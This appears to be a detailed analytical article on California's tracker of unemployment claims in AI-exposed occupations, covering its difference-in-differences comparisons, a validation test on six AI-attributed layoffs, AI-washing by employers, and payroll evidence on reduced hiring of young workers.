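High-exposure claims changed little statewide after ChatGPT came out, but they rose among college graduates, residents of the San Francisco Bay Area, and people who had worked in information or professional services. In the tracker's data, any evidence that AI is already causing Californians to lose their jobs would come mainly from these three groups.

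### Graduates in exposed occupations

Californians with a bachelor's degree filed roughly 13,000 high-exposure claims a month around November 2022, according to Hyman and colleagues. By July 2023 the figure had passed 22,000, a rise of about 70%. By May 2026 it had fallen to about 16,000, 23% above the starting point. Two-thirds of the increase had therefore disappeared by the time the tracker launched. These figures are three-month averages based on the potential score.

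In its launch-day press release, the California Policy Lab gave nearly the same numbers for people with master's degrees and doctorates, almost certainly by mistake. People with higher degrees filed 13.7% of new high-exposure claims in 2023–25, which would be about 7,000 out of 50,000 a month. People whose highest degree was a bachelor's filed 32.3%, or about 16,000.

Graduates from low-exposure occupations are the obvious comparison group. Hyman and colleagues write in their summary that the trend in claims did not noticeably change for low-exposure workers, but later in the report they describe smaller increases among graduates in those jobs too. Only about 6% of low-exposure claims come from people with at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 46% of high-exposure claims. If each exposure group files 50,000 claims a month, graduates file about 3,200 of the low-exposure claims and 23,000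 of the high-exposure claims, so the data for low-exposure graduates are noisier.

Like the statewide share, these counts don't adjust for how many people work in exposed jobs.

### The Bay Area and two industries

High-exposure claims from the Bay–Peninsula region rose by over 50% after November 2022 and stayed high relative to the rest of the state. Workforce growth is unlikely to explain the rise. The Bay Area is the only part of California to have lost jobs overall since 2022, with employment down 0.4%, according to Public Policy Institute of California estimates in HRD's *Is California a preview of what AI does to every state's job*.

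The gap probably looks smaller than it is, because technology workers who commute from the East Bay count in the "rest of California".

High-exposure claims from the information sector and from professional services, where many software developers work, also rose sharply in 2023. Professional services claims stayed high. According to the California Policy Lab's press release, information claims returned to their level before generative AI. The California Center for Population Research's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* repeats this.

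The press release dates the levelling-out to late 2025, which is puzzling because the report's industry data stop in the second quarter of that year. Those data also can't support the report's statement that claims from technology sectors were still high in May 2026.

California's information sector also combines different industries, including Hollywood and software. Its employment fell by 17% between mid-2022 and February 2026, according to figures in HRD. Film and television writers went on strike in May 2023 and actors followed in July, so some of that year's claims may have come from crew members whose productions had stopped.

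Finance and insurance has the largest share of high-exposure claims of any industry on both scores. If AI were replacing office workers generally, banks and insurers would be a good place to look for it. But the researchers' monthly industry chart combines them into one line with all the other industries outside the two technology-heavy sectors.

### Age, gender and race

Hyman and colleagues report in the technical appendix that, among claimants aged 25 to 65, high-exposure claims rose by similar proportions in every age group. This is consistent with research showing that young workers' employment has fallen in exposed jobs, because many young people can't or don't claim benefits. High-exposure claims didn't rise proportionally more among older claimants, although TechRadar said in an alternative headline for Hale's *New report claims AI is leading to job layoffs* (2026) that "older, more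 educated tech workers could be most at risk".

Claims from men and women in the high-exposure group rose together, peaked in July 2023 and then fell back towards their earlier level, with a slightly larger fall for women. If the group's total is close to where it started and claims from graduates are still up, claims from people without degrees must have fallen or grown very little.

Asian claimants are the main exception. Before ChatGPT, their claims from high-exposure jobs were below the November 2022 level. These claims rose by over 25% through July 2023 and were still elevated in May 2026. The difference is smaller on the observed score. Asian claimants from low-exposure jobs also filed more claims, but the increase was smaller, so AI exposure is probably not the whole explanation. Hyman and colleagues conclude that there were no large disproportionate increases by race, which somewhat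 understates a rise that most other groups didn't have.

These groups overlap. An Asian American software developer with a bachelor's degree who lives in San Jose and works in professional services belongs to all of them, so her claim counts in each. The increases may therefore largely reflect the same claims, and they shouldn't be treated as independent confirmation. The researchers say they may look at differences within the education, region and industry groups in future. Comparing Bay Area graduates inside and outside the technology industry would be a good start.

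### Difference-in-differences

To measure the gaps between groups, Hyman and colleagues use a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in one group since a given date and subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general recession, cancels out. For each pair of groups, they fit an equation to the monthly claims indexes, with November 2022 set to 100. In simplified notation, it is:

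index = a × D + m(t) + b(t) × D + e

D is 1 for the group of interest and 0 for the comparison group. The term m(t) captures whatever affected both groups in month t, a is any fixed difference between them, and e is the error. The estimate, b(t), is the extra change in the group of interest by month t, and is zero in November 2022 by construction.

With only two groups, the calculation is simple subtraction. A rise from 13,000 to 16,000 claims puts the index for people with bachelor's degrees at 123 in May 2026. Suppose a comparison group's index is 105 that month:

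b = (123 − 100) − (105 − 100) = 18 percentage points

The first group's claims have grown by 18 points more than the second's, each measured against its own starting level.

The researchers give no standard errors, which would indicate how far chance might have moved an estimate. Standard errors normally depend on how far the data differ from the fitted equation, but this equation fits the data exactly because it has as many coefficients as there are data points. Two groups over the 89 months from January 2019 to May 2026 supply 178 data points, and the equation has 178 coefficients (one a, 89 values of m and 88 of b). The researchers therefore describe the exercise as "purely descriptive" and not as an estimate of what ChatGPT caused.

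Another way to judge whether a gap is unusual is to calculate the same gap for each of the state's 14 regions against the rest of California and see where the Bay Area ranks. If every region were equally likely to come first by luck, the Bay Area would rank first one time in 14, or about 7%. A first-place ranking would therefore be suggestive at best, but it would be more evidence than the appendix offers now.

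The appendix has six comparisons, all using the potential score. In each, the gap was persistently larger after November 2022 than in that month.

| High-exposure claims from | Compared with | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bay Area | Low-exposure claims, Bay Area | Low-exposure claims were unusually high in 2022 |
| Bay Area | High-exposure claims, rest of California | Different mix of jobs and employers |
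| Information and professional services | Low-exposure claims, same industries | Data stop in mid-2025 |
| Information and professional services | High-exposure claims, other industries | Data stop in mid-2025 |
| Graduates | Low-exposure claims, graduates | Trends already differed before ChatGPT |
| Graduates | High-exposure claims, people without degrees | Claims from people without degrees were unusually high in 2022 |

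Differing earlier trends are a serious problem for this method. Suppose the gap between two groups had been growing by half a point a month before November 2022. That trend alone would add 21 points by May 2026, more than the 18 in the example above. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a Stanford payroll study of young workers, has a related problem. Its latest revision acknowledges that the results weaken when education is taken into account and that some trends diverged before generative AI.

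Hyman and colleagues consider the comparison between the Bay Area and the rest of California some of their strongest evidence, because high-exposure claims in the two places had not been diverging beforehand. The comparison rules out anything that affected exposed workers equally across the state. But the high-exposure group is broad, presumably including many programmers in San Jose and more likely consisting of bookkeepers and office clerks in Fresno, so a slump confined to technology companies would produce the same gap as AI.

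### A rise that started early and peaked in 2023

The average exposure score of Bay Area claimants began to rise several months before ChatGPT's release. Frank and colleagues found a similar pattern in national records, where the risk of unemployment in the most exposed occupations also began to rise before the release, then levelled off after it.

GitHub Copilot, an earlier AI product that suggests code as programmers type, might explain the early rise. It became publicly available in June 2022. Frank and colleagues reject this explanation because unemployment risk also rose early in office, legal and architectural jobs, where Copilot had little use. Their argument is convincing for the country as a whole, but less so for the Bay Area, where programmers make up more of the exposed workforce.

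Claims also lag behind employers' decisions. Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced more than 11,000 job cuts on 9 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT came out. Workers who received 60 days' notice would have filed in January 2023, so their claims would appear after ChatGPT's release even though Meta decided on the layoffs before it.

The mid-2023 peak is even harder to attribute to AI. Hyman and colleagues cite figures showing that business adoption of AI rose from under 10% in 2022 to over 50% by February 2026. High-exposure claims from people with bachelor's degrees fell by about a quarter between July 2023 and May 2026, while adoption grew and AI models became far more capable. If AI had caused the peak, claims should have kept rising as more companies used it.

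Employers could have cut jobs because of what they expected AI to do later, but Frank and colleagues describe an experiment that counts against this. When researchers showed employers evidence of how much white-collar work AI could automate, the employers raised their estimates of this but didn't change their hiring plans.

Using November 2022 as the base also affects the size of the increases, because the charts don't appear to be seasonally adjusted. If claims from this group normally ran 10% higher in spring than in autumn, the 23% increase to May 2026 would be about 12% after seasonal adjustment. If they normally ran lower in spring, the adjusted increase would be larger than 23%. Subtracting a comparison group doesn't solve this, because low-exposure jobs have larger seasonal swings. If claims were unusually low in November 2022, a return to normal could also look like a lasting effect.

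The comparison with 2019 partly answers this objection. High-exposure claims from graduates and Bay Area workers were above both their 2019 levels and the November 2022 base, so the increase isn't just a product of one low autumn. The size of the increase is uncertain because claims vary by season.

The best argument that AI is a cause is that claims stayed high after the 2023 surge. Hyman and colleagues accept that the surge itself probably reflects the job market's adjustment after the pandemic, but they find the later claims harder to explain that way. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reached a similar view of the timing from payroll records in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. When they accounted for changes affecting each company as a whole, the decline in young workers' employment in exposed jobs became significant only in 2024. They think other factors explain at least part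 of the earlier fall.

AI probably had little to do with the peak, but it could account for some, all or none of the plateau among people with bachelor's degrees. That plateau amounts to about 3,000 more claims a month than in November 2022, or 6% of all high-exposure claims. AI could even account for more than 3,000 if other causes have eased enough since then that claims would have fallen below their starting level without AI.

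### Over-hiring, interest rates and a tax change

Technology companies hired very fast during the pandemic, when people worked, shopped and entertained themselves online. Frank and colleagues note that job postings for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. That timing fits the early start of the rise in claims. Layoffs caused by overhiring should end once companies have shed the extra staff, and the return of claims to normal in the information sector appears to fit that pattern. Overhiring explains claims in professional services less well.

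Technology companies had announced more than 10,000 layoffs in the Bay Area by late June 2026, more than twice as many as by the same point in 2025, according to KALW's *Bay Area tech layoffs top 10,000 this year* (2026). Hiring decisions from 2021 do not easily explain layoffs that sped up five years later. Apricitas Economics' *California Keeps Losing Tech Jobs* reports that output from software publishers and computer systems designers has risen sharply, so weak demand is not a convincing explanation either. If AI were doing some of the work, one would expect more output from fewer workers, but cutting unproductive staff could have the same effect.

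Higher interest rates make it more expensive to finance growth, and young technology companies often depend on outside money for years before they earn a profit. The US Federal Reserve began its steepest series of rate increases in four decades in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates for the decline in young workers' employment. In a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), they dispute that the decline is evidence of AI's effects.

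The best evidence for this explanation is the national analysis by Frank and colleagues. The apparent effect of AI exposure after ChatGPT's release was large until they accounted for interest rates. An interest rate of 5% was enough to explain most of the change in exposed workers' relative risk of unemployment. The tracker's comparisons don't include interest rates.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues disagree. Using earlier estimates of how employment responds to interest rates, they found that occupations exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs also fell by more than average, whether or not the occupation was sensitive to rates. They acknowledge that the interest-rate estimates use broad occupational groups and cover workers of all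 ages.

Neither side has settled whether AI is the cause. Frank and colleagues have only one recent period of sharply rising interest rates to study, and it overlaps with the spread of AI. The older estimates that Brynjolfsson's team used may not apply to technology companies that had grown used to very low interest rates.

The tax explanation concerns Section 174 of the federal tax code, which from the 2022 tax year required companies to spread the deduction for domestic research costs, including software developers' salaries, over five years. Suppose a start-up earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers' salaries. It would have had no taxable profit under the old rule, but the new rule let it deduct only a tenth of the salaries in the first year, because it treated the spending as starting halfway through the year. The start-up would therefore have $900,000 of taxable profit and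 owe $189,000 in federal tax, with no money left to pay it.

The timing of the tax rule fits well, and the rule affected the workers whose claims rose. But Frank and colleagues present it only as a hypothesis and know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on jobs. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025. If the tax rule had been the main cause, claims from developers should have eased afterwards, but the new wave of Bay Area layoffs in 2026 suggests that they did not.

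California may differ from the national pattern. Frank and colleagues name it as one of a few states where unemployment risk in computer and mathematical jobs rose after ChatGPT's release, and they say that timing alone can't rule out a contribution from AI there. They also name Washington, where Microsoft and Amazon are based, and Alaska, which is not a centre of the software industry, so the pattern isn't confined to places where one would expect AI to arrive first. California's records in their data also have many gaps.

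### Reading a cause into the figures

Hyman and colleagues are mostly careful about causes. They list reduced technology hiring after the pandemic, interest rates and general economic conditions as alternatives to AI. But in the Bay Area section, they argue that the continued high exposure of claimants through May 2026 "indicates AI-related developments have played a role". That is too strong, because a long technology slump would also keep the figures high.

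The headline on Hale's TechRadar article went much further and presented AI as the cause of the layoffs. Other coverage kept the distinction. The Next Web's *California built a tool to catch AI killing jobs* (2026) has a dramatic title, but the article says the tracker can't prove AI caused any single layoff.

AI can also cause layoffs in different ways. A company may lay off support staff because a chatbot answers the calls. It may cut programmers because managers expect AI to replace them next year, or reduce its payroll to pay for data centres. AI is part of the reason in each case, but it has taken over people's work only in the first. The tracker would record the same claims in all three.

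### What records of AI use by employers would add

Hyman et al. and Frank et al. both say that separating AI from other causes requires data on which companies use it. Researchers could then compare workers in AI-exposed jobs at companies that adopted AI with workers in the same jobs at similar companies that didn't. Both groups would have faced the same interest rates, tax rules and pandemic boom.

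| Invented monthly claims per 1,000 exposed workers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that adopted AI | 5 | 9 | +4 |
| Similar companies that did not | 5 | 8 | +3 |

If the two sets of companies were the same size, the tracker would show claims rising from 5 to 8.5 per 1,000 workers. Adoption data would show that claims rose by 4 per 1,000 workers at the companies that adopted AI and by 3 at those that didn't, so AI might explain one extra claim per 1,000 workers at the adopting companies.

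Even then, the answer could overstate or understate AI's effect. Companies that were already planning to cut costs may be more likely to adopt AI, so layoffs they would have made anyway would be attributed to it. A company that adopts AI may also win customers from a rival, and the rival's resulting layoffs would be treated as evidence against an AI effect even though AI had caused them.

Measuring adoption is difficult too. Frank and colleagues consider a study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum the closest existing design. The study identifies adopters by their advertisements for specialised generative AI jobs, so it misses companies that only buy chatbot subscriptions for their staff. Surveys or purchase records would identify more adopters, and ideally would also show when each company started using AI and for which jobs. The California Policy Lab can already link claims to particular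 employers, but it lacks information about their use of AI.

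## Testing the tracker on known layoffs

For the June report, the California Policy Lab tested the tracker by linking unemployment claims to employers. Hyman and colleagues picked layoffs that companies had publicly blamed on AI and found that claims rose sharply in the week those layoffs took effect. The test shows that large layoffs of workers exposed to AI appear quickly in the claims records, but not that the tracker can distinguish AI layoffs from others.

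### Six employers

The researchers chose six large employers from a list of technology layoff announcements. Company statements and news coverage at the time suggested that these employers cut jobs because they had adopted AI, not as part of general cost-cutting. The layoffs took place between March 2024 and April 2025. For each one, the researchers took the planned date from the employer's WARN notice and counted unemployment claims from its workers from ten weeks before that date to ten weeks after.

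Before the layoffs, about 100 people a week filed claims, apparently across all six employers combined. The researchers attribute these claims to ordinary turnover. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed high for weeks afterward. A disproportionate number came from high-exposure occupations, as defined by the observed score.

The published chart lines up the six layoffs as if they had all happened in the same week, although they were spread over more than a year. Its spike is therefore taller than any in the actual weekly claims.

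Hyman and colleagues estimate that roughly 58% of the affected workers filed within ten weeks, after adjusting for normal turnover. Confidentiality rules prevent them from publishing totals for each employer, and they don't show the calculation, but it presumably works like this:

filing rate = (claims after the layoff − claims expected from normal turnover) ÷ workers laid off

Suppose the six employers laid off 2,000 people and 2,160 claims came in over the next ten weeks. If normal turnover produced 100 claims a week, it would account for 1,000 of them. The other 1,160 would give a filing rate of 58%. If turnover produced 120 claims a week, the rate would be 48%, so the estimate is fairly sensitive to the assumed level of turnover. It may also depend on the numbers in the WARN notices, which are planned layoffs. If an employer cut fewer jobs than it announced, the filing rate would look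 too low.

### What the spike establishes

The result partly eases the concern that professionals exposed to AI rarely file for unemployment benefits. More than half of the affected workers filed, many of them immediately, so severance packages evidently didn't stop most of them. In the 2022 national survey, 23% of unemployed graduates had filed, though that group included people who had quit.

People who lose their jobs in mass layoffs may be unusually likely to file for benefits, though. They can tell each other about benefits, and nobody is likely to accuse them of misconduct. A programmer who loses her job alone at a small company might be less likely to file. The six employers also came from a list of technology layoffs, and AI layoffs may be spreading to other industries. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that the outplacement firm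 Challenger, Gray & Christmas found consumer products makers and insurers among the companies that cited AI for job cuts in November 2026. Workers at those companies may file at a different rate from technology workers.

The test also used more detailed information than the public can see. The researchers knew which employers to look at, when each layoff would happen, and how many claims came in each week. The dashboard has no employer names, and its main series is a three-month average for the whole state. The test is therefore good evidence that the claims records can reveal layoffs, but weaker evidence that the lab's charts can.

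### No comparison layoffs

Hyman and colleagues write that the high-exposure claims after these layoffs further validate AI exposure as a way to measure AI-related job loss. To support that, they would need to show that layoffs with other causes look different, but neither the main report nor the technical appendix includes any such layoffs.

Suppose a software company with 70% of its employees in high-exposure jobs loses its biggest customer and cuts every department by a fifth. If everyone files at the same rate, 70% of the resulting claims come from high-exposure occupations. The statewide share is 38% on the observed score, so the layoff looks heavily tilted towards exposed workers even though AI had nothing to do with it. The right benchmark is the company's own staff, or layoffs at similar companies.

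The choice of score makes this problem worse, because the observed score ranks programmers very highly and the six employers came from a list of technology layoffs. Almost any large layoff at such companies would probably have produced many high-exposure claims.

A better test would add technology companies that cut similar numbers of jobs in the same months but blamed lost business or earlier over-hiring. Exposure would help identify the cause if high-exposure occupations accounted for, say, 80% of claims after the AI layoffs and 60% after the others, but not if they accounted for 70% after both. The lab already has the claims needed for this test. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* explains that, from July 2027, a new California law will also require employers to disclose in their WARN notices when AI causes a mass layoff. This could make both kinds of layoffs easier to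 find.

Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk rose in AI-exposed occupations before ChatGPT came out, which gives some reason to expect false alarms from the tracker.

### Do employers overstate AI's role?

Even a test with comparison layoffs would depend on employers giving their real reasons. According to Fortune (2026), the market research firm Forrester uses the term "AI-washing" when companies blame AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons, or when they lay people off because they expect AI to save labour, before it has done so.

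Companies have a motive to blame layoffs on AI. The consultancy Oxford Economics argued in January 2026 that blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to problems such as past over-hiring (Fortune, 2026). Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab suggested to Fortune (2026) that companies would prefer not to discuss trouble with tariffs or falling immigration. Even Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and has an interest in AI looking capable, told an interviewer in February that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. He added that AI was also displacing some workers (Fortune, 2026).

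Investors don't reliably reward these announcements. Mark Ma, who studies how companies use technology, and his colleagues examined hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements by US public companies. He writes in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that share prices barely moved on average when companies announced the layoffs. That slightly weakens the motive, but managers may still hope to do as well as the payments company Block, whose shares jumped on news of AI-related cuts. Ma's team also found that some companies laid people off before investing in AI, to free up money for it.

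Surveys are more useful than motives here, because companies have less to gain from impressing a survey-taker than from impressing investors. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?* describes a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 60% had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since only the 60% includes small cuts, but it suggests that many companies cut jobs based on what they expected from AI.

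Other surveys find few AI layoffs of any kind. In August 2026, the New York Fed found that 4% of service firms in New York and northern New Jersey had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months, and that no manufacturers had (*Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs*, 2026). The service-sector figure was 10% in 2024 and 1% in 2025 (New York Fed, 2025), so there is no clear trend.

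The Census Bureau asked businesses nationwide how AI had affected their total employment over six months. In the round that ended in February 2026, 2.0% reported a decrease and 2.3% an increase (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, but on average the executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

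Workers report something similar. *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (Revell, 2026) describes a Gallup survey in which only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason. But they may not know why their employer chose them.

None of this proves that the six employers in the California test exaggerated. If 2% of businesses cut jobs because of AI, some public announcements will be accurate, and the lab tried to choose those. But it relied on company statements and news coverage, where AI-washing would appear. It can also be hard to judge whether AI caused a layoff. In an example from the Irish Times (2026), Meta cut 1,000 jobs from its virtual-reality division in January 2026 while moving money to AI devices. AI was part of the reason, but Meta was changing its products, not automating the jobs.

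Employers may also understate AI's role when they have no one to impress. A company could plausibly credit AI in a call with investors but leave the AI checkbox empty on the state's layoff form. GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reports that no employer blamed AI in New York's layoff notices, which covered nearly 28,300 workers by early 2026. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, said that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

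If some of the six employers did exaggerate AI's role, some of the layoffs behind the spike would be ordinary ones, even though they produced the kind of claims that the researchers treat as a sign of AI.

### How large a layoff would show up statewide

The six employers normally had about 1,000 claims in ten weeks, so another 1,000 would double the count. Statewide, workers in occupations with high exposure on the potential score file roughly 50,000 claims a month, so an extra 1,000 would add 2%. If all 1,000 came in one month, the three-month average would rise by 333, or 0.7%. At a 58% filing rate, 1,000 claims correspond to about 1,700 layoffs.

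That is too small to stand out. In October 2026, the average fell by about 700 claims on the potential score and 1,300 on the observed score, and the California Policy Lab described the change as within the range of recent fluctuations. A rise of the same size would presumably have been unremarkable too. For a one-month event, the number of layoffs behind a given change is:

layoffs = 3 × change in the average ÷ filing rate

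With a change of 700 and a filing rate of 58%, that gives about 3,600 layoffs. The number grows quickly if fewer people file.

| Filing rate | Layoffs behind 1,000 extra claims | Layoffs that raise the average by 700 | Layoffs that raise the average by 1,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 1,700 | 3,600 | 6,700 |
| 40% | 2,500 | 5,300 | 9,800 |
| 25% | 4,000 | 8,400 | 15,600 |

These figures are illustrative, because one month's change can't define the normal range. If changes of 700 are typical, a cautious reader might wait for one twice as large, which would take about 7,200 layoffs at the 58% rate. The calculation also assumes that everyone laid off worked in a high-exposure occupation and chose a matching entry on the claim form. If only half did, it would take twice as many layoffs to produce the same change. Claims also arrive over several weeks, often in more than one calendar month, so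 the change in any single update could be smaller.

Block cut 4,000 workers in February 2026, and its co-founder Jack Dorsey said that a smaller team could do more with the tools the company was building, according to The Irish Times. If half of those workers lived in California, all in high-exposure jobs, and 58% of those Californians filed in the same month, they would have added 1,160 claims and raised the statewide average by about 390, or 0.8%. Even if all 4,000 had lived in the state, the average would have risen by only about 770, slightly more than it fell in October.

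Lasting job losses are easier to see on the chart, but they can still go unnoticed in the monthly notes. Suppose AI began to cause 3,600 extra layoffs every month, adding about 2,100 claims. The average would rise by 700 in each of the first three months and then level off. Each note compares the latest average with the previous one, so it could describe the change as ordinary, even though about 43,000 people would lose their jobs over a year. Across the whole series, claims would settle about 4% higher, a noticeable rise that could easily have other causes.

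The single-month counts respond faster than the average, but an extra week-ending Saturday in one of the months easily hides a 2% rise.

A rise in claims is easier to detect in narrower groups. People whose highest degree is a bachelor's were filing about 16,000 high-exposure claims a month in May 2026. If this group filed 1,000 extra claims in one month, its count for that month would rise by about 6% and its three-month average by about 2%. Claims from smaller groups also fluctuate more, which would offset some of this advantage.

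## Job losses that produce no claim: what other measures show

An employer can cut jobs without laying anyone off by not replacing people who leave. The tracker doesn't record these losses because people who retire or quit for another job have no unemployment claim to file. Studies of payrolls, résumés and household surveys can detect them. The best-known study finds that employers have cut back on hiring young people for AI-exposed jobs while layoffs have stayed low.

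### How a company shrinks without a layoff

Suppose two insurers in Sacramento each employ 100 people in customer service, and 15% of them leave every year for other jobs or retirement. Both companies install a chatbot and decide they need about 61 people. The first stops hiring and waits. The second lays off 39 people at once and goes on replacing anyone who leaves. If 58% of laid-off workers file, the rate Hyman and colleagues estimated for six mass layoffs, the result is:

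| Invented example | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Unemployment claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops hiring | 100 | 85 | 72 | 61 | 0 |
| Lays off 39 people | 100 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 23 |

The hiring freeze also makes the workforce older. If the first insurer used to fill its vacancies with people in their early twenties, nobody replaces the 25-year-olds who turn 26. After four years it has no staff aged 22 to 25, even though it hasn't dismissed any young people.

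Small changes in hiring matter a lot for total employment. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that US employers made 5.4 million hires in September 2026, or 3.4% of payrolls, and 1.6 million layoffs, or 1%. If the hiring rate fell to 3.3%, employers would make about 160,000 fewer hires a month. Layoffs would have to rise by 10% to remove as many jobs. The extra layoffs would raise unemployment claims, but most of the people who weren't hired would have no new claim to make.

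The tracker's age data can't fill this gap. The downloadable table includes the 16-to-25-year-olds missing from the charts, but it covers only those who lost a job and applied for benefits.

### Payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised in August 2026, uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The researchers sort occupations into five groups by GPT-4's ratings of their potential exposure to AI, apparently the same ratings the tracker uses.

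Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. The study's headline figure compares the two:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19, or 19%

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs. This doesn't mean that a fifth of these workers lost their jobs. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Workers over 35 in exposed jobs show no comparable gap, and the researchers find no widespread displacement across the economy.

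To see how the gap arose, the researchers counted a hire whenever someone appeared on a firm's payroll who hadn't been there the month before, and a separation whenever someone disappeared from it, whether they quit or were laid off. Separation rates have fallen since 2022, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. The gap therefore came from hiring. If this pattern holds in California, the state could lose many entry-level jobs without the tracker showing it.

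The decline among young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations may well extend to California. It was steepest in the West, at about 21%, compared with 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. It was also steeper in states with the most Claude use relative to the size of their labour force.

The study also uses Anthropic's data to separate two kinds of AI use. Anthropic classifies each conversation as automation, where the user hands over a task, or augmentation, where the user works on it with the model. Young workers' employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of automation in an occupation, but showed no clear relationship with augmentation. This is some of the better evidence for an AI effect, because higher interest rates wouldn't obviously hit the jobs with the most automation hardest.

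Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates the main series every month. At its launch it covered about 25,000 firms, which had employed 4.6 million workers in November 2022. ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year before, the 34th consecutive month of contraction. The run therefore began in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. Richardson had put the annual fall at 4.3% in June.

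The Stanford Digital Economy Lab last updated the dashboard on 21 October. It shows that over the past year, employment of young women fell by 5.4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth. Employment of young men fell by 3.1% in the most exposed fifth but rose by 1.1% in the least exposed. AI exposure can't explain why employment of young women also fell in occupations with very little exposure.

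### Objections to the payroll findings

Critics have proposed several other explanations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues test most of them. Their main test compares the change in young workers' employment between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, adjusting for one rival explanation at a time.

| Adjustment | Gap for ages 22 to 25, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
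| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates barely change the result, although the older estimates behind this adjustment mostly reflect industries that produce goods.

Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference. It halves the gap, and the remainder is only weakly significant, or not significant at all once the other two adjustments are added. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that this adjustment may remove part of the AI effect itself, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so they treat the estimates with and without it as the ends of a range. It's hard to narrow that range with these data, since no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. But when the researchers looked only at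 occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, exposed jobs still did worse for workers up to about age 30, which a slump in the market for graduates can't easily explain.

Young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs between 2018–19 and mid-2020, as the pandemic shut down in-person work. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The researchers count the first 13 points of the fall as a return to normal, complete by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and the other 17 as something new. They argue that a correction should have stopped at the old level, but the decline went on for more than three years. This is persuasive if 2018–19 is the right baseline.

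The remote-work dispute is harder to settle. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, and found that the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on ADP's records, but found that the AI link grew stronger and the remote-work link faded. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the data. The two studies also define "junior" differently, one by role and the other by age.

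A general hiring slowdown could also hit young workers in exposed jobs hardest, even if AI had no effect. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so more of the people in them start work at 22 or later and depend on current hiring. But the researchers find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

The study's within-firm estimates have become less stable. These compare more and less exposed jobs at the same employer, which removes the effect of anything that affects the whole company equally. In August 2025 they showed a fall of about 11% for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Since the researchers improved how they match and fill in occupation codes, the same method shows a fall of about 5% for that group, which is not statistically significant, and a significant fall of about 12% for the second most exposed fifth. With less restrictive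 rules on which firms to include, the falls are roughly 7% and 11%, and both are significant. The most exposed jobs show the smaller decline, which is odd and not what a simple explanation based on AI would predict.

The paper's headline number changed at the same time. Earlier versions led with estimates adjusted for company-wide shocks, 13% at first and later 16%. The current 19% has no such adjustment, so the three figures don't form a single worsening trend. The unadjusted estimate rose from 15% to 19%.

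### Do ADP's firms represent the country?

ADP's clients include few very small firms, and a larger share of workers in the sample are in exposed occupations than in the country as a whole. The researchers therefore compared the sample with the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, for 2022 to 2024. The table shows how much further young workers' employment fell in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed.

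| Sector | ADP payrolls | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and finance | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 points | −4.9 points |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 points | −1.5 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |
| Goods-producing | −3.7 points | +5.7 points |
| All sectors | −13.2 points | −1.9 points |

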